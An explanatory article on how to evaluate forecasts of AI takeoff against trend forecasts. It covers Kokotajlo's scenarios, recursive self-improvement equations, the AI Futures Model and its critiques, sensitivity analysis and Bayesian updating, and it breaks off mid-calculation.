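# Evaluating forecasts of AI takeoff and of sudden changes in the pace of AI progress

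## How does a forecast of takeoff differ from a forecast that current trends continue?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the practice of predicting what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Much of it extends measured trends. For years, researchers have recorded how much computing power the largest AI models need for training, how well models score on tests, and how long a task they can finish unaided. Several of these quantities have grown at a fairly steady rate. A trend forecast, or "business as usual" forecast, is a prediction that a measured quantity will keep growing as it has so far. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts the growth of training compute for leading models at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A trend forecaster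 would expect roughly the same growth next year.

Other forecasters expect the trends to give way to much faster growth because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, with less and less human work. A modest example is a model that writes some of the code for training its successor. If the effect were strong enough, it would amount to a regime change, a lasting change in the process that generates growth, after which the old trend no longer predicts new data. The Industrial Revolution was a regime change for the world economy. In AI, the predicted regime change is called takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability.

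Sarma and colleagues contrast two ways of measuring takeoff. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, calling takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days and "slow" if it took decades to centuries. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The two measures can give different results for the same events. If AI went from human-level to superintelligent inside a laboratory within a week, before any customer used it, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure, but economic statistics would not yet show the change.

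### What makes a statement a forecast

A forecast that others can check needs a date, a probability and criteria, fixed beforehand, for resolution (settling the question as true, false or a number). "AI will transform science before long" can never turn out false, because it has no date and nobody has agreed what would count. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* added a more precise account of what "powerful AI" would have to mean and a probability of around 6%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better.) As Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasting platforms have to narrow "reaching AGI" to something verifiable, and a narrower target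 is easier to hit, which probably makes their dates earlier.

There are several ways to judge forecasts once they resolve. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy occur. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state the probabilities they actually believe. One such rule sets the penalty at the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.25 if they state 90%, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty. Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolve within about a year. Eli Lifland, a co-author of one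 of the scenarios below, is an example.

A last tool, the likelihood ratio, compares hypotheses rather than forecasters. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a test result had a 60% chance under takeoff and a 20% chance under business as usual, the ratio is 3 and the result is evidence for takeoff. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't help to decide between them.

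AI forecasters have names for the quantities they argue about. Some of the figures in the table come from the mid-2026 forecast update of the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, as a single quantity | Three times the compute, with methods twice as efficient, gives six times the effective compute |
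| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80% | The 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A scale that combines many benchmarks into one capability score; AECI is Anthropic's internal version | The AI Futures Project put the current level at 161, rising 15 points a year |
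| Uplift | The factor by which AI help speeds up a stated kind of work | With a coding uplift of 2, engineers do a week's coding in half a week |
| Automated Coder | The point at which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | Kokotajlo's median guess is that this corresponds to a coding uplift of about 20 |
| Pace multiplier | The speed of actual progress divided by the speed a scenario predicted | Progress due in nine months that takes twelve gives 0.75 |

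### Two scenarios by the same author

A scenario is a dated, detailed story of how events could unfold, containing many separate predictions. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that most people instead forecast by naming an event, a date and a probability. He said they have good reason to, since a full story is bound to get many things wrong. He still thinks scenarios are worth writing, because writing out each step can make a possibility seem more or less plausible.

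Kokotajlo's two well-known scenarios show the contrast between a trend forecast and a takeoff forecast. He wrote the first, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. He based the story on extrapolated trends. He took the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of falling compute costs and improving algorithms and made the near-term decline about 50% faster. By 2025, each factor would make training ten times cheaper, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost ten million. In the story, people in 2026 use AI assistants for serious work and the stock market is excited, but world economic growth has not sped up. Kokotajlo had meant to continue until the story reached a singularity or some other end, but he stopped at 2026.

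In April 2025, Kokotajlo published a sequel, *AI 2027*, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional leading company through 2025 and 2026 as its AI agents get better at coding. During 2027, those agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The writers explained that their forecast through the end of 2026 relied heavily on extrapolating straight lines for compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up research and progress rises above those trends, which they considered inherently much less predictable.

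Kokotajlo compared his 2021 scenario with *AI 2027* in reply to a question from the commenter Thane (2025). He wrote that the 2021 scenario tried to predict fairly ordinary growth in AI capabilities and its effects on society. *AI 2027* does the same "for about two years, then the intelligence explosion starts and things go wild". He found *AI 2027* more speculative than the 2021 scenario had felt when he wrote it, and said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 scenario did in 2025.

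The number of years covered is a poor guide to how difficult these forecasts are. The 2021 story covered five years, but as Kokotajlo told Collier, it had to get through only a few technical transitions: from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, reaches its turning point in under two years, but it adds large organisations of cooperating agents, models that learn continuously, new architectures and the intelligence explosion itself.

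### Evidence, past cases and errors

A trend forecast relies on a series of past measurements and on the method's track record. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested that record on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past date, they extended the recent trend using only data up to that date and compared the forecast with later costs. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost, *y*, changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock, so the forecast for τ years ahead is today's *y* plus τ times the estimated drift. The expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/*m*, where *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated drift. With *m* = 5, as in most of their tests, the typical error twenty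 years out is about nine times the error one year out. This error is large, but its expected size is known in advance, which let Farmer and Lafond estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

No comparable error formula exists for takeoff. The forecast rests on the causal argument that more capable AIs do research faster, which makes them more capable, which makes them faster again, as Lifland explained to Filan in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. To derive a date from this argument, modellers need equations for the feedback and estimates of quantities that nobody has yet observed at the relevant levels.

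Trend forecasts can also be tested against far more past cases than takeoff forecasts can. Farmer and Lafond could score 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. That number makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the forecasts overlap and the researchers had excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs showed no significant decline over the full record. The remaining data still contained breaks in trend, but they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. There are very few past regime changes on the scale of takeoff. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of world production with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. That gives only two transitions, and machines did not take over research in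 either. Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode within a century.

Collier put the sceptical case to Kokotajlo that at almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that you would not live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo answered that the prediction depends on which trend one extrapolates, because the economy's growth rate has itself risen over the long run. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* similarly argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. These replies refute the claim that a regime change is impossible, but they do little to show that one is due in a particular year. To show that, a forecaster has to rely on the causal argument.

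It is easier to tell when a trend forecast is wrong, because it fails when the measured value falls outside its stated range. A takeoff forecast can be wrong about whether the break comes, when it comes, or how fast progress is afterwards, and forecasters usually allow for a range of outcomes on each. *AI 2027* places takeoff in 2027 but allows that it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, which means anything from about ten weeks to five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and readers might treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A 2027 without takeoff would therefore refute the scenario's dates but not most of the team's beliefs.

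Errors in a trend forecast also show up sooner than errors in a takeoff forecast. If time horizons are predicted to double every seven months but don't grow at all for fourteen, they will be at a quarter of the predicted value, and anyone following the measurements will have noticed the error well before then. A takeoff forecast matches the trend forecast until shortly before the predicted change in pace, so early data barely favor one over the other (the likelihood ratio is near 1). One reader of an AI Futures Project post asked whether the project's revised model could be tested at all before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended.

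### Do long trends already include such changes?

One might object that the two kinds of forecast are hard to separate, because every long trend already averages over past changes of method. For example, between 2019 and 2025 the field went from models that continue a text to agents that reason and use tools, and the time horizon kept doubling about every seven months on average. *AI 2027* itself counts the switch from game-playing systems to large language models as ordinary algorithmic progress. On this view, AI that does AI research is just the next change of method. Sarma and colleagues raise the related possibility that more automation of research is needed just to maintain the present pace.

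The scenarios don't fully separate continuing trends from takeoff either. The 2021 text has AI helping to design chips by 2024, with a small but growing effect. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up the leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026, well within the part of the scenario based on straight-line extrapolation.

A forecast of takeoff is based on the claim that a feedback loop changes the growth process itself. Earlier changes of method made researchers more productive, but a laboratory that wanted more researchers still had to hire and train people. Once AI systems can do the research, each improvement to them also adds to the supply of researchers. Coefficient Giving makes the general point from growth theory that growth can accelerate when the inputs can accumulate and have increasing returns.

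This reply is right about the mechanism but does not settle the pace. New ideas may become harder to find, and experiments still need computing power, so the added labour could be just enough to keep progress on its existing trend. In that case there would be no regime change in the sense used here, however much of the work AI did. The dispute is over how strong the feedback is. Kokotajlo agreed in the comments under the AI Futures Project post that exponential growth is much more common than growth faster than exponential, but he still expects the faster kind for time horizons.

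### A jump, a steeper trend and continuing acceleration

"Faster progress" can mean three things. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year. In a one-off jump, it quadruples overnight and then goes back to doubling every year. On a steeper trend, it starts doubling every six months and keeps that pace. Under continuing acceleration, the next doubling takes nine months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

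| | End of year 2 | End of year 3 | Middle of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| One-off jump | 16 | 32 | 45 |
| Steeper trend | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Continuing acceleration | about 5 | about 28 | about 150 |

At the end of year 3 the three alternatives have almost the same value but different slopes. The jump puts the quantity permanently two years ahead of schedule, but it is not a regime change, because growth afterwards follows the old process. The steeper trend is a regime change, and it matches the pattern in Hanson's account of economic history, where each mode has its own constant growth rate. Under continuing acceleration, the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines an economic version of this, the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 hypothesis that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the world economy.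 The acceleration in the table would make the quantity infinite at the end of year 4 if it continued, so in practice some limit has to interrupt it.

*AI 2027* allows for such limits. In one illustration, AI research suddenly goes a hundred times faster. If the cost of training a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns set in. The cost would fall by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000 within weeks or months, then level off. On a chart covering decades, this would look like a very large jump, although the people living through it would have seen a takeoff.

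A single strong result cannot show whether progress has jumped, moved to a steeper trend or started to accelerate. The AI Futures Project judged that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, was above the company's long-term ECI trend. That result fits all three possibilities equally well, and only the slope of later results can distinguish them.

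## How do takeoff models reach their dates, and how can the models be tested?

Modellers get a date for takeoff by writing the feedback loop between AI and AI research as an equation, estimating its inputs and running it forward in time. A small change in one input can move the date by decades. The largest revision so far to the best-known model came mainly from changes to the model itself and only partly from new data.

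### The simplest feedback equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured as the amount of research work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Better software does more research, so the speed at which A rises depends on A:

dA/dt = kA^(1+m)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^m. The constant k scales the growth rate, and m determines how it changes as the software improves. If m is 0, g stays the same and A grows exponentially, as in a trend forecast. If m is above 0, g rises as A grows, and if m is below 0, g falls.

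Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives m from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this equation, research labour L produces new ideas at the rate δL^λA^(1−β), where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, the return to research effort, is at most 1, and is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research, L equals the available computing power C times the efficiency A of the software. Substituting CA for L gives dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β), so with constant computing power, m is λ − β. Progress accelerates if the extra research from better software outweighs the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement.

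If m is positive, the equation implies that A^(−m) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 1/(m·g) years, where g is the present growth rate. At that moment A becomes infinite, or "blows up". If A now doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and A blows up after about 7 years with m = 0.2 or about 29 years with m = 0.05. The table gives A as a multiple of its starting value.

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
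|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −0.2 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14 | 30 |
| m = 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| m = 0.05 | 2.0 | 9 | 45 | 259 |
| m = 0.2 | 2.1 | 15 | 368 | 44 million |

After one year, the m = 0.2 path is growing only 16% faster than at the start, and A is about 5% above the trend. Almost all of the difference comes in the last two or three years.

If m is positive, growth keeps accelerating, and each doubling takes 2^(−m) times as long as the one before. With m = 0.2, the first doubling takes about eleven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into 7.2 years, so some limit must interrupt the growth before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise.

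### Delays, ceilings and bottlenecks

In the simple equation, each improvement speeds up research at once. A real laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before using it. Ord calls the time needed for one round of this process the generation time, and proves that it matters more for blow-up than the size of each improvement. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then, whatever the value of m.

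Blow-up is possible only if generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on chips that they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. If the generations took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the sum would grow without limit and there would be no blow-up.

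Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In one scenario he finds plausible, growth rates rise as AI takes over research from people. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential before leveling off near a ceiling, such as the limits of the hardware or the training data. This is mathematically much less dramatic than blow-up, but it might be no easier for people to manage. If AI research became ten times faster and never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

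Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also builds a delay into the loop and asks when a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. This happens when a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, is above 1. R is similar to the number of people one patient infects. Here a is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. However much research a laboratory does, gains can't grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, a small lead could at most double every six months.

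In Burtsev's basic model, adding money or researchers speeds up progress without changing R. Progress can therefore be fast when R is below 1, and a system with R slightly above 1 can look ordinary for some time. R can fall back below 1 as research gets harder, which ends the self-amplifying period. R can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories that learn from each other, even if it is below 1 for each laboratory alone.

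In Burtsev's simulations, feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence more than the time to AGI. Without feedback, AI reaches a chosen threshold for AGI after 24 years and one for superintelligence 72 years later. With weak feedback and R below 1 throughout, the two periods shrink to 21 and 53 years. With R slightly above 1 for part of the time, they are 13 and 12 years. With the strongest feedback, they are four and a half years and less than six months. Burtsev based the 24 years on expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the results are not forecasts. But they illustrate how two forecasters can differ by a few years about when AGI will arrive and by decades about how long superintelligence will take after that.

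A third complication is that "better AI" covers two kinds of improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets out of a unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates without more chips or people only if both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits how fast it goes.

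Tadepalli estimates a returns ratio for efficiency and another for capability. The efficiency ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Efficiency has recently grown at a rate of about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The capability ratio is 3.45, based on the growth of time horizons and the estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from plausible ranges and found that both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published estimates.

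These results give rough values of m. In the simple equation, the returns ratio r equals λ/β, so m = λ(1 − 1/r). If researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), a ratio of 1.07 makes m about 0.07, and software that now doubles yearly would blow up in about 22 years. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Software would blow up in about two and a half years at the upper end and never at the lower end. These calculations leave out the capability condition, but they show that the data on returns can do little to narrow the range of dates.

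### How the AI Futures Model dates the Automated Coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model to replace the models behind *AI 2027*, and the new model contains a more detailed version of the same loop. As effective compute grows, AIs can do a larger share of coding tasks. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to get total research effort. That effort makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns as in Jones's equation, and more efficient software raises effective compute again.

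To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters need to estimate how much effective compute it would take. Nobody has built one, so they extrapolate from something they can observe today. Since August 2026 they have had three ways of doing this.

The original method extends the trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The forecaster guesses which horizon an Automated Coder would have and calculates when the trend will reach it. For a similar milestone in the *AI 2027* model, Lifland chose ten years of human work and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. If horizons doubled every seven months, that disagreement alone would shift the forecast by about 44 months. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, changing from accelerating to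 steady exponential growth moved the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2029 to 2034.

The second method, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the team extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, or about 21 months. In the full model, growth is close to exponential when full automation is far off, but the doubling time shortens as AIs take over the remaining tasks.

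The evidence for these inputs is thin. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2 and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. METR considered its own result too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months to correct for Mythos Preview's above-trend result, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time estimated from the surveys is still right if employees always overstate the excess by the same factor, but it is too short if they have become more enthusiastic over time.

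The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's yearly revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on things other than capability, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The team expects revenue growth to slow, so its median assumption for current growth is five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them into one distribution of dates.

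After the Automated Coder, the model has two more stages. In the first, AIs improve at research taste until they match the best human researcher and can do all AI research. In the second, they advance to superintelligence. Faster coding helps less and less during these stages because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress then depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which also determines the sign of m.

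With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of research uplift would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. In the takeoff model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. But the December 2025 settings were so uncertain that doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of all the simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% by judgment, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips.

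### titotal's critique and the corrections

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model for *AI 2027*. That model estimated when a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger version of the Automated Coder, would arrive. After reading the code as well as the explanation, titotal argued that the model's basic structure had little support.

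The main target was the accelerating curve for time horizons, which the forecasters weighted at roughly 40%. On this curve, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. This sum doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only a billionth of a second of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The forecasters also gave the 10% no range of uncertainty, although changing it to 5% would have doubled the total to 90 months.

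titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022, AI research had been going at 0.6 times the speed it would have had without any help from AI, which makes no sense. And titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, both with three adjustable numbers and both very close to the points. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a few months. With only 11 data points, titotal considered a model with six or more adjustable numbers far too complicated.

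The modellers replied later in the year and agreed that the backwards result came from a bug, which had made their median for the superhuman coder nine months too early. After they fixed everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They paid each critic $500. They rejected the overall verdict, arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines and that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone.

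They also defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. A horizon is measured in human working time, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They added that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project may need little more to handle a two-year project. They answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a less capable AI would be at an earlier and slower part of the curve.

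The last answer deals with the billionth of a second, but the date still depends on just two numbers. An error of one month in the first doubling time moves the date by ten months. The argument from infinite horizons gives a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but not to expect it now or at 10% per doubling. Ord adds that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI might still be poor at learning from experience or at original research.

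The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, and its makers attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. In the five-year comparison, about two years of the difference arose because the new model gave AI a smaller effect on research before full automation. The old model left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research effort would permanently double the growth of software efficiency. In Jones's equation, a one-time doubling of effort raises growth only temporarily, because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. The modellers attributed about a year each to limited computing power for experiments, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and new estimates of other inputs.

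In August 2026, the team corrected the model again. In the earlier version, a better training method improved the simulated AIs immediately, although a company has to train a new model to benefit from it. Adding this delay, which Ord calls generation time, made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. The team had left it out of the stage where it matters most. They wrote that there might be similar things they had not yet thought of, and Lifland lengthens his own timelines partly for that reason.

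### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

| Inputs | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (uplift of 2 now, 20 at the milestone, doubling every 5 months) | 21 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in the Anthropic survey | 13 |
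| Present uplift of 1.2, the upper METR figure | 33 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 42 |

The milestone's exact definition hardly matters here, which is one reason the team prefers uplift to time horizons. Better measurements of present uplift and its growth would help much more. In a large model, such an analysis can also show how the parts interact. One reader of the AI Futures Project's December post changed how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets and found that the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence increased from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer traced most of the increase to the supply of computing power, which grows more slowly if takeoff starts later.

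Tadepalli varied all the inputs together and calculated how much knowing one of them exactly would reduce the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

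Sensitivity analysis tests only the factors the modeller has included. Varying the model's settings could not have revealed the missing training time, because the model had no setting for it. Tadepalli's own model leaves out computing power for experiments and represents better-than-human research taste only as extra efficiency. A 45% share of the uncertainty within the model may therefore be a much smaller share of the uncertainty about the world.

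### Predicting data that the model has not seen

A stricter test is to fit a model to early data and compare its predictions with later data, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. Running a model backwards, as titotal did, is a weaker version because the modeller already knows the past data. After the bug fix, the accelerating curve for *AI 2027* matched earlier time horizons much better than before, but the modellers admitted that this was partly luck, since they had not checked the fit before publication.

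Some inputs to takeoff models have been tested against later data. A model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023 put AGI at around 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The later data showed that the inputs were wrong, but not whether the equations for the feedback were right, because AI had not yet done enough of the research.

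The feedback itself is hard to test early, because after one year the m = 0.2 path is only about 5% above the trend. That difference is far too small to see in the four estimates of efficiency progress that Tadepalli combines, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, meaning that software becomes 1.1 to 3.2 times as efficient each year. After five years the two paths would differ more than tenfold and the test would be easy, but the faster path would then be only about two years from blow-up.

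Even precise measurements might not show whether AI capability would grow to infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would still be finite at every date. The outcome depends on how the software behaves at levels nobody has reached, so Ord treats measured acceleration as limited evidence. Burtsev recommends measuring the parts of the loop directly, including how much a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity and how long a development cycle takes.

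The test also needs a simple trend for comparison. If a straight line predicts new data as well as a model with many parts, the comparison gives no reason to trust the extra parts. titotal later remarked that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year, while the accelerating curve had not. Another commenter argued that calendar time often predicts technology surprisingly well because the forces that speed it up and slow it down roughly cancel. For computer chips up to 2010, a trend by year fitted slightly better than one by cumulative investment. A simple trend can predict well for years and still fail once AI does most of the research, so its success is much better evidence against feedback that is already strong than against feedback that comes later.

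### Comparing models and methods

When people working separately reach the same answer, it is less likely to be the result of one person's mistake. Tadepalli collected estimates of returns to software research that allow a limited comparison. Their central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Growth accelerates only above 1, so the chess estimate implies no acceleration, while the others imply acceleration. Some of the spread may be real, because ideas may get harder to find at different rates in chess and in language models.

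Several of the published models also rely on METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's data on computing power, and most use some form of Jones's equation. A mistake in one of these would shift the results of every model that uses it in the same direction. It would be more informative to compare different models using the same inputs, because any remaining difference would come from their structure, such as whether they include training time or a shortage of computing power for experiments.

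Kokotajlo met the same problem within a single model. In August 2026 he was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The three methods use different observations (test results, staff surveys and company accounts), but Kokotajlo chose the thresholds and growth rates for all three, and he already had a view of when the Automated Coder would come. Someone who expects it in about two years may find a revenue figure or a time horizon plausible because it fits that date. The team acknowledged that this bias was possible and said they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs.

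Suppose each of the three methods has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add almost no accuracy. With highly correlated errors, the methods are also likely to agree closely whether or not their shared date is right, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is very weak evidence for the date. A better check would be to have a different person set the inputs for each method without knowing the others' choices. Kokotajlo's fourth source of support, a date obtained by adjusting *AI 2027* for the actual pace of progress, is even less independent because he co-wrote the scenario.

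### Experiments on returns to research

The estimates of returns come from historical data, in which staff, computing power and knowledge all grew together. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth, measured partly on models from April 2024 to November 2025, by growth in laboratory staff since late 2022. If laboratories made much of that progress by running more experiments on more chips, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution. AIs that added research labour but no chips would then achieve less than the ratio suggests.

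An experiment could separate these causes. A laboratory could give similar teams the same starting model and the same goal, such as reaching a certain test score with less computing power, and vary the number of researchers or AI agents. Comparing the teams' gains would show the return to extra labour, λ. Varying the number of chips instead would show how soon a shortage of computing power stops progress. To estimate β, the laboratory could repeat the exercise from a more advanced starting model and measure how much more work the same percentage gain takes. Unlike in historical data, the laboratory would choose the mix of people and chips. However, short projects would probably miss large ideas that take years, and a few dozen researchers are a poor guide to millions of AI copies.

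Researchers have begun to measure one other input, research taste. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units. Kokotajlo had already assumed 3 and did not change his estimate.

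## Why is a scenario that contains both a trend and a takeoff hard to verify, even if it is right?

A takeoff scenario such as *AI 2027* matches a plain trend forecast until the predicted break. So even if the whole scenario is right, the success of its predictions for 2025 and 2026 would be good evidence that the trend continues but very weak evidence that a takeoff will follow.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose someone gives takeoff a 30% chance, and the early data had a probability of 0.6 if takeoff is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. The revised probability of takeoff is

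0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 34%

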